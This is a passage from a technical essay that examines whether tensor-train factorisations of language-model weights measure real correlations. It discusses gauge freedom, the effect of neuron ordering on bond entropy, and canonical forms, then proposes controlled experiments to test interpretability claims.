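In the quantum simulations that Physics World describes, each tensor represents a site that holds a particle, and larger bonds capture the correlations between sites more accurately. Cutting a chain of particles at one bond divides a real object into a left half and a right half. We can write its state as

ψ = λ₁L₁R₁ + λ₂L₂R₂ + …

where the L's are states of the left half, the R's are states of the right half, and the squares p_k = λ_k² add up to 1. These squares are probabilities. A suitable measurement would find the left half in state L_k with probability p_k, and the right half would then be in state R_k. The entropy across the bond is

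S = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

The entanglement entropy between two halves of a quantum state is zero if the halves are independent, and a bond of dimension r can carry at most log₂ r bits of it. Truncation therefore has a physical meaning here, because it drops the least likely joint states.

The same formula can be applied to a weight matrix if p_k is the k-th squared singular value at a cut divided by the sum of them all, but these fractions are not the probabilities of any event. An entropy of zero means all the blocks of the reshaped matrix are multiples of a single block, and a high entropy means the blocks have little in common. The "correlations" are therefore similarities between blocks of weights. The company accordingly refers to correlations between parameters, not between neurons, in TechRadar's *Rewriting the blueprint, not removing bricks*.

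Two neurons are correlated if they tend to be active on the same inputs. This depends on the data as well as the weights, so TT-SVD, which uses only the weights, cannot measure it. TT-SVD also ranks patterns only by singular value, so it can drop a small pattern that the model depends on. Tomut and colleagues acknowledge that truncating one layer at a time ignores the other layers, and they retrain the model for that reason. If truncation removed only irrelevant correlations, retraining would have little damage to repair.

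In physics, tensor trains with small bonds work best when distant parts of a system are only weakly correlated. Hamreras and colleagues note that correlations in text fall off slowly with distance, which suggests that tensor trains are poorly suited to language data. Images seem a better match for two-dimensional networks. This argument concerns data, though, and a model's weights need not have the same structure as the text it learned from.

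### What passes through a bond

In the stack view, each core that software applies in turn is a linear layer with mostly zero weights. As a matrix, the first layer in the three-core example is

Ĝ₁ ⊗ I ⊗ I

where Ĝ₁ is the first core written as a 1,600 × 16 matrix and each I is a 16 × 16 identity. This matrix has 16 potentially nonzero weights in each row.

There is no nonlinear function between the layers of the stack, so every value at a bond is a linear function of the original input, and a linear probe on the input could read it too. The chain adds only a particular choice of which inputs to combine. Each value at the first bond combines 16 inputs whose positions differ only in the first digit, such as 5, 261, 517, ..., 3,845. If those inputs are entries of the residual stream, their numbering is arbitrary, so there is no obvious reason for these 16 to form a meaningful group.

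Software can also start with the last core, so that each intermediate value combines 16 neighbouring inputs instead. Hamreras and colleagues regard such alternative stacks as complementary views of one computation. All of them give the correct output, but an engineer chooses the order of multiplication, so it isn't a sequence of steps that the model learned. A feature that appears in only one stack therefore needs independent evidence that the model uses it.

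### Bond features in a digit classifier

To look for meaningful features, Hamreras and colleagues trained a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits. One of its layers was a two-core tensor train with a bond dimension of 32. For each image, they averaged the 32 values belonging to each bond coordinate to get that coordinate's activation. For each coordinate, they took the 100 test images with the highest activation and the 100 with the lowest, and found the share of each group that showed its most common digit. The coordinate's purity is the larger of the two shares.

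In the listed example, eight of the 32 coordinates looked very specific, with a purity of 1.00, meaning all 100 images for that coordinate showed the same digit. But averaged over five training runs of each network, features were purer in a control network that had two ordinary linear layers of matching width in place of the tensor train.

| | Tensor train | Dense control |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 97.9% | 97.9% |
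| Mean purity | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Active features specific to one digit, threshold 1.5 | 54% | 55% |
| Active features specific to one digit, threshold 2 | 100% | 98% |

The last two rows come from a second test. For each coordinate, Hamreras and colleagues computed the average activation for each of the ten digits and rescaled these averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coordinate "fires" for a digit if the digit's rescaled average is further from zero than a chosen threshold. At their main threshold of 1, all 32 coordinates in the model they examined fired for at least two digits.

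The 100% at a threshold of 2 follows largely from arithmetic. The squares of the ten rescaled averages add up to 10. If two averages were above 2, their squares would add up to more than 8. The other eight averages would have to add up to less than −4 to keep the mean at zero, so their squares would add up to more than 2, and the total would exceed 10. A coordinate can therefore fire for two digits at this threshold only if one average is above 2 and the other is below −2.

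The bond dimension of 32 was also the largest this layer could need, so the main test involved no truncation. In further runs with bond dimensions from 10 to 32, purity showed no clear trend. The experiments show that the bond carries information about digits, as a dense layer does, but they do not show that truncation selects the meaningful part.

Hamreras and colleagues accept that tensor-train features are not inherently more specific. They argue that the advantage is having more internal structure to examine, but leave open whether this produces more stable or causally meaningful explanations. They also propose factorising sparse autoencoders, but have not yet tested this. In their example, the features for "red" and "blue" would share a tensor for "colour" and differ only in smaller tensors below it.

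### Changing the cores without changing the layer

Suppose one bond coordinate, a, is active on images of 3s and another, b, on images of 8s. We can replace them with a + b and a − b, then change the next core to recover a and b as half the sum and half the difference of the new values. The layer still gives exactly the same output for every input, but each new coordinate is active on both 3s and 8s.

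This is gauge freedom. In general, we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse at each bond and absorb them into the neighbouring cores:

G_k[i_k, j_k] → S_{k−1} · G_k[i_k, j_k] · S_k⁻¹

The S's cancel when we multiply the chain, so many sets of cores are equivalent, and the purity of a bond coordinate depends on which set training happened to produce. The same is true of the dense control, which has no nonlinear function between its two layers. Ordinary hidden neurons don't have this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and applying it to a sum is not the same as applying it to each term and adding the results.

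Because of gauge freedom, networks that take cores as their input can give different predictions for the same tensor. Huang and Kileel (2026), in *Tensor network structured neural networks*, trained such networks on three problems from physics and mathematics. They then flipped the sign of one coordinate at the middle bond of each test input and adjusted the neighbouring core to match. The inputs still represented the same tensors, but the networks' predictions changed by 14%, 13% and 49% on average. A person who interprets individual cores could also mistake a change of gauge for a change in the tensor.

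The standard solution is to put the cores into a canonical form, which fixes the gauge by convention. Huang and Kileel do this in two sweeps. The first runs from left to right and makes the cores orthonormal, so that they preserve lengths. The second runs from right to left and chooses each bond's coordinates from a singular value decomposition, with a fixed rule for signs and ties. They proved that any two chains for the same tensor, with the digits in the same order, then have identical cores. Applying this procedure to the inputs reduced the differences in predictions to zero.

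Uniqueness doesn't guarantee stability, however. Singular vectors are poorly determined when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, if a diagonal matrix has entries 1 and 0.99, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns its leading singular direction by 32°. If the diagonal entries were 1 and 0.5, the same change would turn it by about 1°. The singular values of trained weights often fall slowly, so a little retraining could rearrange the canonical coordinates even if the layer barely changed. Singular value decompositions also can't fix the gauge in looped networks such as tensor rings, though they can in chains and trees (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024).

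A canonical form doesn't give the factors meaning either. On one problem, predicting the lowest-energy state of a chain of 16 spins, Huang and Kileel compared three ways of preparing the input. The error was 15% with cores taken directly from TT-SVD, 0.8% with canonical cores and 0.007% with cores written from the physical formula. In the last set, particular positions in the cores always held the same physical quantities. Consistent coordinates greatly reduced the error, but coordinates with a known physical meaning reduced it much further. No such physical formula is available for a trained weight matrix.

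### Changing the order of the neurons

The singular values and entropy at a bond don't depend on the gauge, meaning they are the same for every equivalent set of cores. But both depend on how the neurons are numbered.

Consider a layer of four hidden neurons, each of which copies one of four inputs. Its weight matrix is the 4 × 4 identity. We can renumber the neurons by swapping rows of this matrix, provided we swap the matching columns of the next layer's matrix too. The network still computes exactly the same function. Here are the unfolded matrices for three orders, with each 2 × 2 block written out as a row:

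```
identity      last two rows    middle two rows
              swapped          swapped
1 0 0 1       1 0 0 1          1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0          0 0 1 0
0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0          0 1 0 0
1 0 0 1       0 1 1 0          0 0 0 1
```

| Order | Singular values | Bond dimension | Entropy | Relative error if truncated to bond dimension 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 1 | 0 bits | 0% |
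| Last two rows swapped | √2, √2 | 2 | 1 bit | 71% |
| Middle two rows swapped | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 87% |

Reordering the neurons doesn't change which input each one responds to or how correlated any two of them are. But the entropy can take its lowest or highest possible value depending on the order, so it can't be measuring correlations between neurons. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a bond dimension of 1, eight give 2 and twelve give 4.

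In physics, these three matrices could represent operations that an experimenter could tell apart. If the two digits of the row number were the states of two quantum bits, the identity would leave both bits unchanged, the second matrix would flip the second bit whenever the first was 1, and the third would swap the two bits. In the network, however, the two digits are only parts of a neuron's number.

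The four orders with bond dimension 1 are those that only relabel the values of a single digit, such as exchanging the first pair of rows with the last pair. They illustrate a more general rule in *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (2018), that a unitary transformation of the outward indices, such as relabelling their values, doesn't change the surroundings of any bond. The problem arises when reorderings mix digits, as nearly all reorderings of a large layer do.

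Each feed-forward block of LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons. The number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits, and every order gives the same model. But truncating the tensor trains at a fixed bond dimension would keep different patterns for different orders, so which correlations are discarded as "irrelevant" depends on how the neurons are numbered as well as on the network. Ordinary low-rank factorisation avoids this problem because reordering the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged.

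### Indices and orders that carry meaning

The objection about ordering applies to the index digits that reshaping creates. Tarasov and colleagues distinguish these imposed indices from natural ones, such as attention heads, experts and layers. If we factorise a stack of experts and then renumber them, the ranks stay the same and only the rows of the expert factor change order.

Entropy along a natural index is therefore well defined. Zagitov and colleagues measured slowly falling singular values for the 128 experts in a middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These values give an entropy within 0.01 bits of the 7-bit maximum, and renumbering the experts does not change the result.

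Natural indices don't remove gauge freedom. In a Tucker decomposition, we can multiply a factor matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate by applying the inverse to the core tensor. A set of "meta-experts" is one of infinitely many sets that produce the same experts, so naming individual meta-experts requires a further reason to prefer one set.

The CP decomposition provides such a reason in some cases. As Tarasov and colleagues explain, an exact CP decomposition with R terms is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its terms, if its factor matrices satisfy Kruskal's condition:

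k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N ≥ 2R + (N − 1)

Here k_n is the largest number such that any k_n columns of the nth factor matrix are linearly independent. It can't exceed either R or the length of the index. For example, the query weights of one LLaMA 2 7B layer can be arranged as a 4,096 × 128 × 32 tensor, indexed by residual-stream dimension, dimension within a head, and head. With more than 128 terms, the sum of the three k_n is at most R + 128 + 32, so Kruskal's condition can hold only up to R = 158. A CP decomposition of that size has about one twenty-fifth as many numbers as the original weights, whereas a random tensor of this shape needs 4,096 terms for an exact decomposition. An accurate approximation may therefore need more terms than the condition allows, although the condition is sufficient and not necessary, so larger decompositions can still be unique. Even then, uniqueness only settles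 which factors to examine, and doesn't show that they correspond to anything the model uses.

Factors can also have a probabilistic meaning under stricter conditions. A tensor train is a hidden Markov model if it represents a probability distribution and its cores are non-negative and suitably normalised. In such a model, an unseen state changes from step to step and influences what we observe. The bond dimension is then the number of hidden states. Tarasov and colleagues stress that this interpretation doesn't apply to ordinary weight matrices, whose cores contain negative numbers and don't describe a random process.

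Another reply is that a good order may itself be informative. If one numbering of the neurons makes the bonds unusually small, the neurons it places together might have related functions. Storing the order would take only about 22 kB for each feed-forward block of LLaMA-3-8B, and we don't need to store it if we reorder the neighbouring matrices to match. Reordering rows and columns improves TQCompressor's results, which shows that order matters for compression, but not that the groups have a meaning.

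The large number of possible orders also makes it easy to find false patterns. EinSort, a method for compressing the cache of keys and values, relies on the fact that a matrix is much easier to approximate at low rank once its elements are sorted. This works even for random numbers, because sorting moves the disorder from the matrix into the record of where each number belongs. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that record could take about 22.6 bits per entry, more than the 16 bits of a typical weight. Reordering whole neurons allows far fewer arrangements, but a search over neuron orders still needs a comparison with the same search on random matrices.

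### Methods built for interpretation

Tensor structure is more useful for interpretation when the indices have a meaning from the start. For example, a matrix product state can represent the probability of a complete record, such as a log entry with ten fields, using one core per field. We can then detect anomalies by flagging records with low probability. Because we can sum over any field exactly, we can also find which field is surprising given the rest.

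Entropy has a clear meaning in such a model. Two yes-or-no fields share no information if they are independent, and 1 bit if they always agree and both answers are equally common. Reordering the fields may change the bond dimension the model needs, but it doesn't change how much information these two fields share.

*Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023), a regularly updated survey, lists work by Puljak et al. that uses matrix product states for transparent classification and anomaly detection. This work replaces a neural network with a simpler kind of model, so it doesn't explain an existing one. Other projects in the survey build a tensor network that approximates a trained black-box model. Heidari and Rabusseau use theirs to compute how features contribute to a prediction, individually and in combination, without repeatedly querying the original. The calculation is exact for the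 approximation, but it explains the original only to the extent that the two models' outputs match.

Bilinear layers change the network just enough to make its weights directly readable. They are gated feed-forward blocks without the nonlinear function on the gate. Each hidden neuron multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by another, so any chosen output is a sum of terms of the form (g·x)(u·x). Tarasov and colleagues explain that a tensor with three indices describes such a layer exactly. For one output, this tensor reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and

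output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)²

where the v_i are the eigenvectors of Q and the λ_i are its eigenvalues. Suppose the output is x₁x₂. Then

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first eigenvector responds to what the two inputs have in common and raises the output, while the second responds to their difference and lowers it. We get this description from the weights alone, and it doesn't change if we renumber the hidden neurons. But most current language models have a nonlinear function on the gate, so Tarasov and colleagues call this the most demanding route to interpretability, since it requires pretraining a new model.

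Two newer methods analyse ordinary transformers. PolySAE adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder, which lets the autoencoder distinguish a compound concept from its parts merely occurring together. On GPT-2 small, this takes about 3% more parameters. TensorLens writes the entire transformer as a single tensor that connects every input position and coordinate to every output position and coordinate. The tensor depends on the input text, so it describes one run of the model rather than a fixed set of mechanisms. For 100 tokens in GPT-2 small, the full tensor would have 5.9 billion entries.

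Parameter decomposition is closer to what people might hope to get from tensor-train cores. It splits a trained network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights, and trains them so that each is as simple as possible and only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. In early demonstrations in 2025, the method recovered mechanisms in small artificial networks whose correct decomposition was already known. TT-SVD has no comparable requirement. It computes a small set of numbers that reproduces the weights, regardless of whether the outputs for different inputs depend on different parts of that set.

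### Evidence that would support a mechanistic reading

An experimenter could use one feed-forward block of a trained language model to test whether the bonds reflect a real grouping of neurons. They would first choose a rule for ordering the neurons, such as placing those that respond to the same text next to each other. They would then factorise the block in that order and in 20 random orders, with the same bond dimensions. If the order made no difference, the chosen order would have the smallest error only one time in 21, so a clearly smaller error for that order would be evidence that the grouping is real.

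Next, the experimenter would put the cores into canonical form and repeat the factorisation after a little more training. Features that appear in both factorisations are candidates for interpretation. Where several singular values are nearly equal, the experimenter should compare the space spanned by the corresponding coordinates, since the individual directions may rotate freely within it.

The candidate features also need to be compared with others, such as features from an ordinary SVD of the same size and random mixtures of the same bond coordinates. People or another model could label every feature using half of the text, then predict where it will be active in the other half. If the random mixtures were just as predictable as the candidates, there would be no reason to think that the model uses the particular coordinates the factorisation produced.

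To establish a mechanism, the experimenter would need, as well as prediction, to remove or change one bond feature inside the running model and check that this had the specific effect the label implied, with the same kind of controls as in activation patching. For the claim about censorship, that would mean removing the identified weights before any retraining and comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random weights.

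The entropy proposal needs a different test, because entropy and truncation error come from the same singular values. An experimenter could compute both for every matrix in a model, truncate one matrix at a time and record the rise in perplexity. Entropy would be informative if it predicted this rise better than truncation error alone, and if that advantage disappeared when the neurons were randomly reordered.
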